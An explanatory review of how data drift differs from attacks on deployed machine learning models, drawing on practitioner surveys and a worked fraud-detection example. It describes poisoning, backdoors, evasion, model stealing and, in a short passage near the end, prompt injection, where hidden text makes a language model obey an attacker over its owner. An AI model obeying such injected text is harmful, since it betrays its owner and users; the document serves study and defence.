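# Data drift and organisational obstacles as security and reliability concerns for deployed machine learning systems

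## What is data drift, and how does it differ from an attack?

Data drift, often called distribution shift, is a difference that develops over time between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts the program until its answers fit a set of past cases, and its owner then applies it to new ones. This works only while the new cases resemble the old, and the resemblance tends to weaken as customers change their habits, diseases come and go with the seasons, and software teams alter the forms that collect the data. An adversarial attack, by contrast, is a deliberate attempt to make a model fail, or to extract its training data or the model itself. Either can cause a model to give bad answers, and the people who run it may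 find it hard to tell which has happened.

### A fraud classifier in use

A deployed model is one part of a longer pipeline. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes that pipeline for the anti-fraud department of an online business, based on the writers' experience at the travel site Booking.com. Software turns data from users' buying and selling on a platform into features, the model's inputs, such as the amount of a purchase or the age of an account. If someone has established whether a case was fraudulent or honest, that finding becomes its label. The model learns from past features and labels, then scores each new case. A decision system combines the score with rules that human investigators have written. The system may let the purchase through, ask for more verification, block it, or send it to an investigator, whose finding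 becomes a new label for the next round of training.

In fraud detection, the correct answers arrive slowly, so engineers call them delayed labels. According to Tax and colleagues, an investigation takes minutes to days, and a notice of fraud from outside can take weeks. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in one real system, only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. If the system blocks a purchase, a reliable label may never arrive, because nobody finds out whether the purchase would have proved fraudulent. So for days at a time, the business can see its model's inputs and outputs without knowing which outputs were right.

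### Kinds of drift

X stands for the features of a case and Y for the correct answer. P(X) is the distribution of the features, P(Y) measures how common each answer is, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given the features.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a travel site takes many more bookings from phones abroad in summer, but a booking with any given set of features is exactly as likely to be fraudulent as it was in winter. The patterns the model learned still hold, but it may perform worse because many bookings are now of a kind that was rare in its training data. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) measures covariate shift in Belgian card transactions from March to May 2015, so the shift can happen within months.

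Label shift is a change in P(Y), the distribution of labels, while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs for each label, stays fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the standard illustration. A clinic trains a pneumonia predictor in August on chest X-rays, of which 0.1% show the disease. In January, the same predictor classifies 5% of patients as having pneumonia. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray, but more people have it. Lipton and colleagues suspect the true figure would be even higher, because a model trained when the disease was rare will tend to classify uncertain cases as healthy.

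Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, a shop's fraud model may have correctly learned that a delivery address different from the cardholder's is a strong sign of fraud. If the shop then launches a gift service, thousands of honest customers will also send orders to other addresses, and the pattern will no longer hold.

These definitions overlap because label shift usually changes P(Y|X) as well. Lipton and colleagues point out that a cough is ordinarily weak evidence of pneumonia but may be much stronger evidence during an epidemic, even though the disease produces coughs at the same rate as before. Much label shift would therefore also count as concept drift if a change in P(Y|X) were enough. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) avoids this by requiring both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) to change for concept shift. This distinction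 is sensible for the fraud classifier. A change in the number of frauds of a familiar kind is label shift, while a change in what frauds or honest purchases look like is concept drift.

People in the field use these terms more loosely. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and global drift, according to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023). *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that researchers who work on data streams commonly use "concept drift" for any change, so an engineer who reports concept drift may mean any of the three.

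Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, it is impossible to distinguish label shift from covariate shift using data alone. When labels are missing, both can appear as a change in the inputs, so a team has to add some knowledge of how its data arise. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) considers label shift the reasonable assumption where the answer causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. Fraud arguably fits this description, since the intention to defraud comes first and produces the odd-looking purchase. Both assumptions can also hold together in the degenerate case where the inputs completely determine the answer, because P(Y|X) is then always 0 or 1 and does not change when an answer becomes more or less common.

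A data quality fault can look just like drift, but it comes from an error in the pipeline rather than a change in the world. Tax and colleagues imagine that the team in charge of the registration page makes the age field optional, or that a temperature field switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The distribution of the feature shifts even though the customers have not changed. The remedy is to repair the pipeline, whereas a real change in behaviour calls for a model that adapts to it.

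Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, show that a statistical alert may reveal little about why the data changed. In their example, a website uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and the recorded page visits of younger users suddenly drop. At least three causes could produce the same alert. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, which is harmless. A competitor's flash sale may have drawn younger users away, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed the data format without telling anyone, in which case the pipeline needs fixing.

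### A worked case of label shift

A model's measured performance can drop even if the model has not changed. Suppose a fraud classifier catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of honest cases. Fraud then falls from 10% of all cases to 2%, but the remaining frauds look just like the earlier ones. This is pure label shift, and it leaves both the 90% and the 5% unchanged. Lipton and colleagues prove this from the fact that the model's output depends on the correct answer only through the inputs. If the inputs typical of fraud have not changed, neither has the probability that the model flags a fraud, and the same is true for honest cases.

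| Per 1,000 cases | Fraud at 10% | Fraud at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 100 | 20 |
| Frauds caught (90%) | 90 | 18 |
| Honest cases | 900 | 980 |
| Honest cases wrongly flagged (5%) | 45 | 49 |
| All cases flagged | 135 (13.5%) | 67 (6.7%) |
| Precision | about 67% | about 27% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.9% |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are frauds. If π is the fraud rate, the model flags a share 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) of all cases, and precision is 0.90π divided by that share. As the fraud rate falls, the first term shrinks and the second grows slightly, so honest customers come to make up most of the flagged cases. An investigator who used to find fraud in two out of three flagged cases now finds it in roughly one out of four. Tax and colleagues stress that investigators have limited time and that alerts must be precise to avoid alarm fatigue, so the model has become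 less useful to investigators.

This deterioration shows up only in some measures, however, so whether the classifier has "got worse" depends on which one its owners watch. An honest customer still has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, and the number of missed frauds per 1,000 cases drops from ten to two. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the model judges correctly, even rises slightly. But accuracy is a poor guide when fraud is rare, because if 2% of cases are fraudulent, a model that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

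### Four attacks

Four of the many types of attack on machine learning recur in surveys of practitioners. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) includes a survey that covered all four.

In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data or labels so that the model learns something false. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites a demonstration by researchers on a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Malicious records made up 8% of the training data, and they changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

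In an evasion attack, an attacker alters an input so that the trained model misclassifies it, without changing the model. For example, a fraudster might split one large purchase into several small ones to avoid detection.

Membership inference means finding out whether a given record was in the training data. If the data come from a hospital, the result may reveal that a particular person was a patient there.

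Model stealing means copying a model by querying it and learning from its outputs. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that it took researchers 1,150 queries and under ten minutes to recover a credit-risk model hosted by the company BigML.

Siva Kumar and colleagues observe that none of the four involves unauthorised access in the traditional technical sense. The attacker can submit purchases, queries or training examples through the same channels as everybody else, and the system processes them like any other data. This is one reason an attack can be mistaken for drift.

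### Security, reliability and a shared symptom

Security concerns failures that an adversary causes, while reliability, or safety, concerns failures that occur without one. Siva Kumar and colleagues, from Microsoft and Harvard, organise their catalogue this way, listing attacks as intentional failures and distributional shift as an unintentional one that threatens the "safety of the system". They give the example of two programs that learned by trial and error to avoid lava in a simulated world, then made mistakes when testers moved the lava slightly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers only attacks and excludes inaccuracy that arises outside adversarial use. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine learning governance, lists concept drift alongside poisoning and evasion as risks to a model's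 integrity, though drift is accidental and an adversary causes the other two.

Drift and attacks are distinct in principle, but Grosse and colleagues found that practitioners conflate them. The confusion is understandable because both can produce the same symptom. In the fraud classifier example, if fraud stays at 10% of cases but someone poisons the training data, the retrained model might still catch 90% of frauds but flag about 27% of honest cases, up from 5%. Out of 1,000 cases, it would flag 90 frauds and about 245 honest customers, so precision would be about 27%, the same as after the fall in fraud. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar attack on spam filters, in which researchers filled spam messages in the training data with words common in legitimate mail, and the filters then raised more false alarms.

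Other figures do distinguish poisoning from label shift. The poisoned model flags 33.5% of all cases and its accuracy drops to 74.5%, whereas under label shift the share flagged fell to 6.7%. But these figures do not show that an attacker was responsible, since a blank age field could raise the number of false flags in the same way. One participant in the survey by Grosse and colleagues had seen such a case. A retrained model performed worse than its predecessor because one malware family was over-represented in its data. This looked rather like poisoning, but the cause was a badly configured filter and, in the participant's words, "not an attack".

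Only some attacks affect the same performance measures as drift. Poisoning that aims to ruin a model as a whole affects its precision, recall (the share of frauds caught) and accuracy, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers in a few chosen cases and may barely change its average performance. Membership inference and model stealing need not change the answers. Steady accuracy is therefore weak evidence that nobody has attacked the model.

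Fraud also shows that a single event can be both drift and attack. Tax and colleagues explain that a fraudster blocked by the decision system is likely to modify the attempt until one succeeds, so fraud detection systems face concept drift almost constantly. Each altered purchase is an attempt at evasion, and thousands of them together change what fraud looks like, which is concept drift by the definition above. Tax and colleagues call this adversarial drift and distinguish it from natural drift, which comes from seasons, events such as COVID-19 and changes to the platform itself. Adversarial drift tends to be gradual, because fraudsters do more of whatever has worked, while a platform change often arrives all at once when new code goes live. "Drift" describes what has happened to the data, but calling it an attack is a claim about somebody's purpose, which the data may not contain enough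 evidence to support.

Retraining a model on recent data, the usual remedy for drift, can help an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues cite detectors of cyberattacks on industrial plants, which operators often retrain because the plant's normal signals change over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can make the detector accept them as normal, and a real attack may later go unnoticed.

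## What do practitioners name as their main security worries?

When researchers ask practitioners about the security of their machine learning systems, most answers concern data protection and ordinary computer security. Practitioners mention attacks on the model itself less often, and drift even less often. When researchers ask what has gone wrong in production, worse model output ranks first and security violations rank fourth. Different groups of people answered these questions, but the wording of the questions probably also explains a good part of the contrast.

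### An open question about security

Grosse and colleagues collected 139 anonymous questionnaires for the survey that also covered the four attacks described above. They had calculated that their statistical tests would need between 67 and 97 respondents, and they aimed higher because some people skip questions. They first recruited through their own contacts and social media posts, then found that direct messages worked better, so they joined Slack communities for machine learning practitioners and wrote to members individually. They did not pay respondents, to avoid attracting people who only wanted the money.

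This recruitment method probably favoured people interested in attacks. One of the communities had formed around the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing models against attacks. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little about the topic, had never encountered it or did not need it in their field.

Machine learning engineers, machine learning researchers and data scientists each made up between a fifth and a quarter of the sample. Of the respondents, 82% reported training in machine learning, 34.5% in security and 28.7% in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models. About a quarter were academics with no industry experience. Fewer than half worked on projects whose models had been in production for a year or more. This matters for drift because a team still choosing a use for machine learning can worry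 about hackers, but it has no deployed model whose data could have changed.

Grosse and colleagues first asked respondents to think of their daily work and their organisation's AI systems, and to write down "the most pressing security challenges" in their own words. They asked this before describing any attacks, so that their own list of attacks would not influence the answers. Almost everyone answered (93.5%), and 22.9% named more than one concern.

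Two of the researchers then gave the answers short labels, or codes, such as "poisoning" or "access control". They worked in four rounds, discussed their differences after each one, and sorted the codes into groups. The coder who used more codes assigned 232, and the two disagreed on 37. The counts below include only codes on which both agreed.

| Group of codes | Times assigned | What the answers mentioned |
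|---|---|---|
| Data | 52 | "data security" (17), sensitive data (17), "data leak" (11), sharing data (8) |
| Security unrelated to machine learning | 35 | user access control, flaws in open-source software |
| Attacks on machine learning | 21 | poisoning (7), evasion (3), model stealing (1), general remarks |
| Security in organisations | 20 | communicating risks (8), protecting intellectual property (7), trade-offs (4) |
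| Privacy | 16 | privacy in general (10), compliance with the law (6) |
| General machine learning problems | 10 | explainability, concept drift |

(The four kinds of data answer add up to 53, one more than the total that Grosse and colleagues give for the group.)

### What the counts can support

One respondent could receive several codes, and a long answer could add to more than one group, so the 154 codes in the six groups do not represent 154 people. Dividing 10 by 139 therefore does not show that 7% of practitioners worry about general machine learning problems. Grosse and colleagues give no percentages for this question for the same reason.

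The question was also about security, and drift normally counts as a reliability problem, so an engineer who repairs a drifting model every week could still leave it out of the answer. The low count is therefore weak evidence of how much drift troubles people. Perhaps more interestingly, the answers that did name drift show that some practitioners think of it as a security matter.

We don't know how many respondents named drift, because Grosse and colleagues count it in the same group of ten codes as explainability, the problem of making a model's decisions understandable, and give no separate figure. At least one of the ten codes was for explainability, so between one and nine were for drift. Poisoning, the attack that respondents named most often, received seven. Attacks as a group clearly received more codes than the group that contains drift, but respondents may not have named any single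 attack more often than drift.

The largest group is also the hardest to interpret, because 28 of its codes come from the brief answers "data security" and "data leak", which could refer to a stolen password, a breach of privacy law, a poisoned training set or a faulty column in a table. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and leave it to future research, but it is large enough to change the ranking. If all 28 answers had meant poisoning, attacks on machine learning would have come first with 49 codes. If only twelve had meant faults in data quality, and the researchers had filed them under general machine learning problems, that group would have overtaken attacks by 22 to 21. Neither reading is especially likely, but they show that little can be concluded from the order of the lower places in the table.

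Grosse and colleagues interpret the answers in two ways that their questionnaire does not quite support. First, they remark that respondents raised ordinary security even though they had "explicitly asked" about adversarial machine learning. The question printed in their appendix mentions only security challenges, so a respondent who wrote about access control had answered it correctly. One respondent defended writing about ordinary security on the grounds that traditional attacks also apply to AI and still seem the most common. Second, Grosse and colleagues conclude that challenges such as data drift are important to their participants, but their counts show only that at least one participant mentioned drift without prompting.

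### Ratings of attacks

Later in the questionnaire, Grosse and colleagues described five attacks in two sentences each, without naming them. Four were the attacks from the previous section, and the fifth was the backdoor, a form of poisoning that teaches a model to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. Respondents rated each attack on a four-level scale from "irrelevant" to "very relevant", or said that they did not know or did not understand, and then gave a reason.

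The researchers also included an attack they had made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. If people had rated it as highly as the others, that would have suggested they were answering without reading.

| Attack, in the order shown | Mean relevance |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.37 |
| Evasion | 1.99 |
| Backdoor | 1.76 |
| Made-up attack | 0.26 |
| Membership inference | 1.71 |
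| Model stealing | 1.71 |

The averages include people who gave no rating, so a figure such as 1.71 does not correspond to a point on the scale that respondents saw. Readers can still use the averages to compare the attacks. Poisoning scored higher than the others, and the differences among evasion, backdoors, membership inference and model stealing were no larger than chance would explain.

Poisoning also came first in the questionnaire, and the researchers could not vary the order. They suspect that respondents tired and gave lower ratings as they went on, though they accept that poisoning may really be the most feared attack. Tiredness could explain part of poisoning's lead, but it cannot explain all the ratings. The score fell to 0.26 for the made-up attack in fourth place and rose again to 1.71 for the next one, so at least some respondents were still reading the descriptions.

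Respondents who reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning rated their worry about evasion at 2.65 on average, against 1.73 for everyone else, and their worry about membership inference at 2.40, against 1.42. People in IT security companies also rated evasion, backdoors and membership inference higher than other respondents. A survey's average level of worry therefore depends on how many specialists it reaches. It is unclear whether knowledge increases worry, because people may learn about attacks after they have begun to worry about them.

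Respondents mostly dismissed attacks for reasons specific to their own systems. The most common reason for calling poisoning irrelevant, coded 14 times, was that outsiders had no access to the training data. In eight answers, respondents doubted that anyone would want to attempt poisoning. Of those who dismissed model stealing, seven said that outsiders could not query the model, and three said that they replaced their models so often that an old copy would be of little use. These reasons are sensible and show that an attack can be a serious danger to one company and impossible at another.

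None of them would protect a model from drift, which can happen without an attacker or outside access to the training data. A hospital that collects all its own records, as one respondent's organisation did with its clinical studies, may be fairly safe from poisoning, but its patients can still change from one year to the next. Grosse and colleagues did not ask respondents to rate drift, so the survey has no drift rating to compare with the 2.37 for poisoning.

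### Attacks understood as ordinary failures

Some respondents' answers led Grosse and colleagues to conclude that practitioners conflate attacks with accidental failures. Six respondents who rated evasion as relevant added that it was not a security issue, and one of them suggested overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of a general pattern. The researchers also applied the code "safety" nine times to answers that called poisoning relevant.

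The descriptions may have contributed to this. The one for evasion began "Altering test data to harm model performance during deployment" and then mentioned specially crafted inputs, but not an attacker or a motive. A hurried reader could mistake it for a description of bad data, and in five answers about evasion, respondents did discuss training data, which evasion does not alter.

People outside machine learning have made the same mistake or simplification. Grosse and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which managers introducing information systems ranked deliberate threats below accidental ones. In another study they cite, ordinary computer users did not distinguish system failures from outside attacks, which the researchers considered reasonable for consumers. Failing to make that distinction is less reasonable for someone who has to decide whether to retrain a model or call the security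 team.

The division between the 21 codes for attacks and the 10 for general machine learning problems is less clear than it looks, because it depends on respondents' wording, and some respondents used the terms for attacks and failures loosely.

### Interviews about attacks

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led the catalogue of failures described in the previous section, had earlier studied companies' security worries with colleagues at Microsoft. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. Most of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government.

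The researchers studied only failures caused by malicious attackers, and they list distribution shift among the topics they did not investigate. The results therefore do not show whether these organisations worried about it.

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues read practitioners a list of eleven attacks and asked which one would affect their organisation most. Poisoning received 10 votes and model stealing 6. Model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model, and backdoors received 4 each, membership inference 3, and adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion, 2. Nobody chose the other five. The researchers suggest that poisoning came first because of the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and began to post abuse within a day. A financial company told them that it feared something similar in the advice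 it gave its customers.

These votes add up to 29, although there were only 28 organisations and each could choose only one attack. The paper's table of organisation types also adds up to 29, so the researchers may have counted one organisation twice. One vote would not be enough to put model stealing ahead of poisoning, but it could change the order of the attacks ranked below them.

Evasion ranked near the bottom here but second in the survey by Grosse and colleagues, which asked a different kind of question. A company that fears poisoning most and evasion almost as much can rate evasion highly on a scale, but it will choose poisoning if it may name only one attack. The companies here also lacked one common reason to fear evasion, since none had physical products such as cars or drones, which an attacker might fool with an altered road sign.

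The same study gives two figures for organisations that were unprepared. In a table on whether organisations secured their machine learning systems, 22 answered no, 3 answered yes, and 3 government organisations gave no satisfactory answer. The introduction states that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools. The two figures would agree if the researchers had added the 3 government organisations to the 22, though they do not say so. The proportions are almost identical, at 88% (22 of 25) and 89% (25 of 28). The wording also differs, and an organisation without the right tools may still be doing something to secure its models.

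Unprepared organisations were not alarmed about attacks on models. All 28 organisations considered the security of AI important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to such attacks. One security analyst said the main threats were malware and spearphishing (deceptive messages aimed at a particular person), while attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". This fits the later survey, in which ordinary security received 35 codes and attacks on models received 21.

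*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) looks more closely at how people think about such attacks. It draws on interviews with 15 practitioners at European companies with fewer than 200 employees, conducted after two multinationals refused to take part. Participants described a project, drew its pipeline and discussed what might threaten it. The interviewers presented particular attacks only after this discussion, and asked how these might work in the participant's own project.

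Five of the 15 practitioners interviewed had not mentioned attacks on machine learning before the interviewers brought them up, and another third reported little concern. But six said they felt insecure about the subject once it was raised, including three of the five who had not mentioned it. Failing to mention a danger in answer to an open question can therefore mean that someone has never thought about it, rather than that they considered and dismissed it. The same caution should apply to drift in the survey of 139.

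Participants also moved between attacks on models and ordinary security without noticing. One participant discussing evasion said an attacker would need to know "which keys we use", apparently meaning cryptographic keys or access tokens. Another took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python package. A third thought membership inference required breaking into the company's computers, although the attack works through ordinary queries. Eleven participants mentioned data breaches, and only three mentioned membership inference. This makes it more likely that many of the vague answers about data in the larger survey referred to ordinary breaches, though a few interviews at small companies cannot prove it.

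Bieringer and colleagues also asked which goals were on each company's checklist for machine learning. Of the 14 participants, 13 listed performance and six listed security. One participant called the machine learning pipeline the less critical security problem, because an attack would only result in unexpected performance. Someone who thinks this way would probably report a poisoned model as a poorly performing one.

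Poisoning again ranked first in a smaller, more recent study. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues' *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five chose poisoning as the best description of a possible attack, two chose altered inputs and one chose reverse engineering. The options did not include drift.

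Kakkad and colleagues also report that people with a background in cybersecurity are more concerned about attacks. They base this on a question that, as printed in the appendix, asks whether machine learning is essential in today's computing. Answers to that question do not measure concern about attacks, so the survey does not support the claim. The finding by Grosse and colleagues that trained respondents rate attacks higher is much better supported.

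### Faults that practitioners have met

In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries about systems in production, without limiting the questions to security. They recruited the first 63 through social media advertisements and direct messages, mostly on LinkedIn, and the other 28 through Prolific, a service that supplies paid research participants. More than three quarters of the respondents were in Pakistan, Australia or the United States, and about half had worked with machine learning systems for three years or less.

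The researchers asked respondents whether they had had problems in production ("runtime issues"), and 70% said yes. Those respondents then described the problems and their causes in their own words. One researcher, supervised by the others, coded the answers into seven themes.

| Theme | Share |
|---|---|
| Model performance | 38% |
| Response time | 25% |
| Infrastructure | 14% |
| Security and privacy violations | 11% |
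| Fairness violations | 8% |
| Consistency and reliability | 3% |
| Accessibility | 1% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they probably refer to the problems that people mentioned and not to the people themselves.

Like the codes for general machine learning problems, the 38% for model performance covers more than drift. The theme includes data drift and concept drift, but also data in the wrong format, rare cases that the model had never seen, and hallucinations, which are false statements that a generative model presents as fact. One participant blamed poor answers on unreliable services from outside suppliers of language models. Naveed and colleagues do not divide the 38% among these causes, so drift's share is unknown.

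The security and privacy theme is just as mixed, covering poisoning, model theft, data leaks and failures to comply with rules. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, the equivalent answers are spread across the groups for data, ordinary security, attacks and privacy, which together hold 124 of the 154 codes. A broad category of security and privacy therefore accounts for about 80% of answers when the question is about security, and 11% when it is about what has gone wrong. The samples and coding methods also differ, but we would expect a question about security to produce mostly answers about security.

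Some faults are also easier to notice than others. In one respondent's example, customers complain at once when a recommendation system collapses under the load of a Black Friday sale, but a competitor who copies a model by querying it may leave no visible trace. Asking practitioners which problems they have met will therefore miss attacks that nobody detected. It can also miss drift, especially where labels arrive late, but drift that does serious harm will usually show up in the results eventually.

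Another question in the same survey helps to separate the effect of wording from the effect of the sample. Naveed and colleagues asked respondents which items on a list they considered priorities for monitoring. Model performance came first again, with 12% of the choices, while security and privacy received 8% each. Together they make 16%, more than model performance, although among the faults their joint share had been less than a third as large. The comparison is rough, because the list offers many narrow options while the fault themes are broad, and because only respondents who had met problems described any. Still, the same group gave security and privacy much more weight when choosing what to monitor than when recalling what had failed.

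| Study | Task | Where drift could appear | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Write down the most pressing security challenges | Only if the respondent counts it as security | Data, 52 of 154 codes |
| Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues | Choose the attack that would affect the organisation most | Nowhere | Poisoning, 10 of 29 recorded votes |
| Kakkad and colleagues | Choose the attack that best describes the danger to neural networks | Nowhere | Poisoning, 5 of 8 answers |
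| Naveed and colleagues, faults | Describe problems met in production | Within model performance | Model performance, 38% |
| Naveed and colleagues, priorities | Choose from a list of things to monitor | Within model performance | Model performance, 12% |

Practitioners can worry most about one problem and suffer most from another, because worry depends on how bad an event would be as well as how often it happens. A team may face drift several times a year, know how to handle it and not worry about it, while a single leak of medical records could ruin the company. One respondent to Naveed and colleagues made this point about healthcare, where a security violation can lead to legal penalties. The rankings of faults and security worries therefore give no reason to neglect security or to think drift is rare.

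### Language-model applications

Prompt injection is the best known of the new dangers that language models have brought. An attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as an e-mail or a web page, and the model follows them instead of its owner's. OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection first on its list of risks for generative AI, according to *LLM Harms* (2025). That list ranks vulnerabilities, so it does not show how many practitioners worry about prompt injection or how they compare it with drift.

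In the survey by Naveed and colleagues, respondents reported using generative AI more often than any other technique. Worse output still ranked first among the faults, and its causes now include hallucinations and failures of outside suppliers. But Naveed and colleagues do not report the faults of generative systems separately, so the ranking for these systems alone could be different.

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations about language models between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, and all had experience with language models. Each participant designed a workflow that used a language model and discussed its weaknesses, then rated the likelihood and impact of five risks that the researchers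 had chosen: hallucination, bias, drift, excessive reliance on the model, and leaks of private data.

The study by Thurner and colleagues has almost the reverse design of the Microsoft interviews. It listed drift but left out prompt injection and poisoning, because the researchers wanted to examine the consequences of using language models, not techniques for attacking them. Participants kept bringing up these attacks anyway, which suggests a real concern, though security professionals may be especially likely to think of attacks. The researchers introduced drift themselves and defined it broadly, as a model whose performance gets worse or that no longer suits changing security conditions. Drift can cause these problems, but so can other things.

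Participants in these interviews worried most about over-reliance, where an analyst trusts a language model that has missed a real attack. Security analysts have long complained of the opposite error, false alarms, which take up their time and make them careless.

It is still unclear whether language models have changed the order of practitioners' worries. Thurner and colleagues interviewed people who use these models for security work, while Grosse and colleagues mostly surveyed people who build or study machine learning systems. A fair comparison would put the same open question to developers of language-model applications. It would also count drift and explainability as separate worries, and do the same for poisoning and leaks.

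## How often do attacks and drift do harm in practice?

Nobody knows how often attacks or drift do harm, because nobody knows how many machine learning systems are in use. In surveys and incident collections up to 2024, which allow only a rough comparison, attacks on models themselves were few, and ordinary break-ins and leaks caused at least as much trouble. Attacks have become easier to find since language models began to operate software on people's behalf. Drift seems to weaken many models that stay in use long enough, but few studies record how much harm followed.

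### Attacks that practitioners had met

In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about their concerns and whether they had already experienced a circumvention of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Twenty-four people (17.3%) said they had, eight of them more than four times. Judging by their descriptions, considerably fewer than 24 had dealt with an attack on AI.

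| What the 24 respondents described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other ordinary attack, such as stolen computing power or a botnet | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five replies, 3.6% of the sample, concerned the model itself. Three of these were evasion cases. One came from recruitment, where users sent spam to improve their chances in a job search. The other two involved autonomous vehicles that misread images and planned dangerous paths, and both respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors deliberately. If there was no attacker, these were reliability failures, which drift may have caused, and excluding them leaves three respondents.

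One of the two poisoning cases is described only vaguely. In the other, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work. They already had access to the labels, and the attack required no technical skill.

If all nine unclear replies concerned attacks on models, the total would be 14 of 139, so between about 2% and 10% of respondents may have encountered such an attack. These percentages measure how many respondents had ever encountered one, not how many attacks happen in a year. Grosse and colleagues add that the academics in their sample may have lowered the count.

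Another answer in the questionnaire suggests that the list of five cases is incomplete. A respondent discussing membership inference described users who tried different comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse models, then shared what they found so that others could get past the models. This is closer to evasion than to membership inference, and it is probably routine for a spam filter.

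About half of respondents rated an attack on their AI in the next twelve months as unlikely or very unlikely, while 17.2% considered it likely or very likely. Grosse and colleagues found no link between encountering a circumvention and the organisation's size, its industry or how long it had used models. However, only 24 respondents had encountered one, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate effect.

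The trade press reports much higher figures. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* cites a finding by the consultancy Gartner that 41% of organisations had experienced an AI security incident. Of these incidents, 60% were data compromises by someone inside the organisation, and 27% were malicious attacks on its AI infrastructure. Most were therefore the kind of event that Grosse and colleagues classified as a data breach, so the 41% figure does not measure the share of companies whose models were attacked.

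### Who can reach the model

Attacks on models may have been scarce because outsiders often lacked the access they needed. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) asked 271 practitioners what a third party could see or submit, and compared the answers with the assumptions in academic papers. The survey ran from April to July 2023 and did not recruit people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so the results describe an earlier generation of systems.

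| Attack | What the attacker needs | Share of respondents whose systems allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and queries | 4.7% |
| Evasion with full knowledge | The model and queries | 4.1% |
| Evasion without the model | Queries and answers | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Queries and answers | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Queries and answers | 37.3% |

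(The last three rows differ slightly because Grosse and colleagues excluded different cases from each calculation.)

Practitioners in the surveys described earlier feared poisoning most, although it is among the attacks for which outsiders least often had direct access. The fear is not irrational, because attackers also have indirect routes. About 42% of respondents who kept their finished training data closed still drew some of it from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it before anyone collected it. Nearly half of all respondents also further trained a model made by somebody else, which could already contain a backdoor. The saboteurs in the labelling case were not outsiders in the sense used here.

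Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are "too generous" to the attacker. Most of the poisoning papers they considered assume that the attacker alters 10% to 30% of the training data. Few practitioners took that share of their data from public sources, since most took either very little or a great deal. Similarly, the attacks in eight papers on evasion without access to the model needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of respondents reported a query limit in that range.

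This second comparison makes attacks look less practical than they are, because a company that allows unlimited queries also allows 500. About 24% of respondents permitted at least 1,000 queries, so an attack from the most common group of papers could work against roughly a quarter of the systems in the sample. Grosse and colleagues make the same point when they discuss model stealing, but their summary of "unpractical amounts of queries" does not reflect it. The criticism still holds for the 52% of respondents who allowed no queries or fewer than 100.

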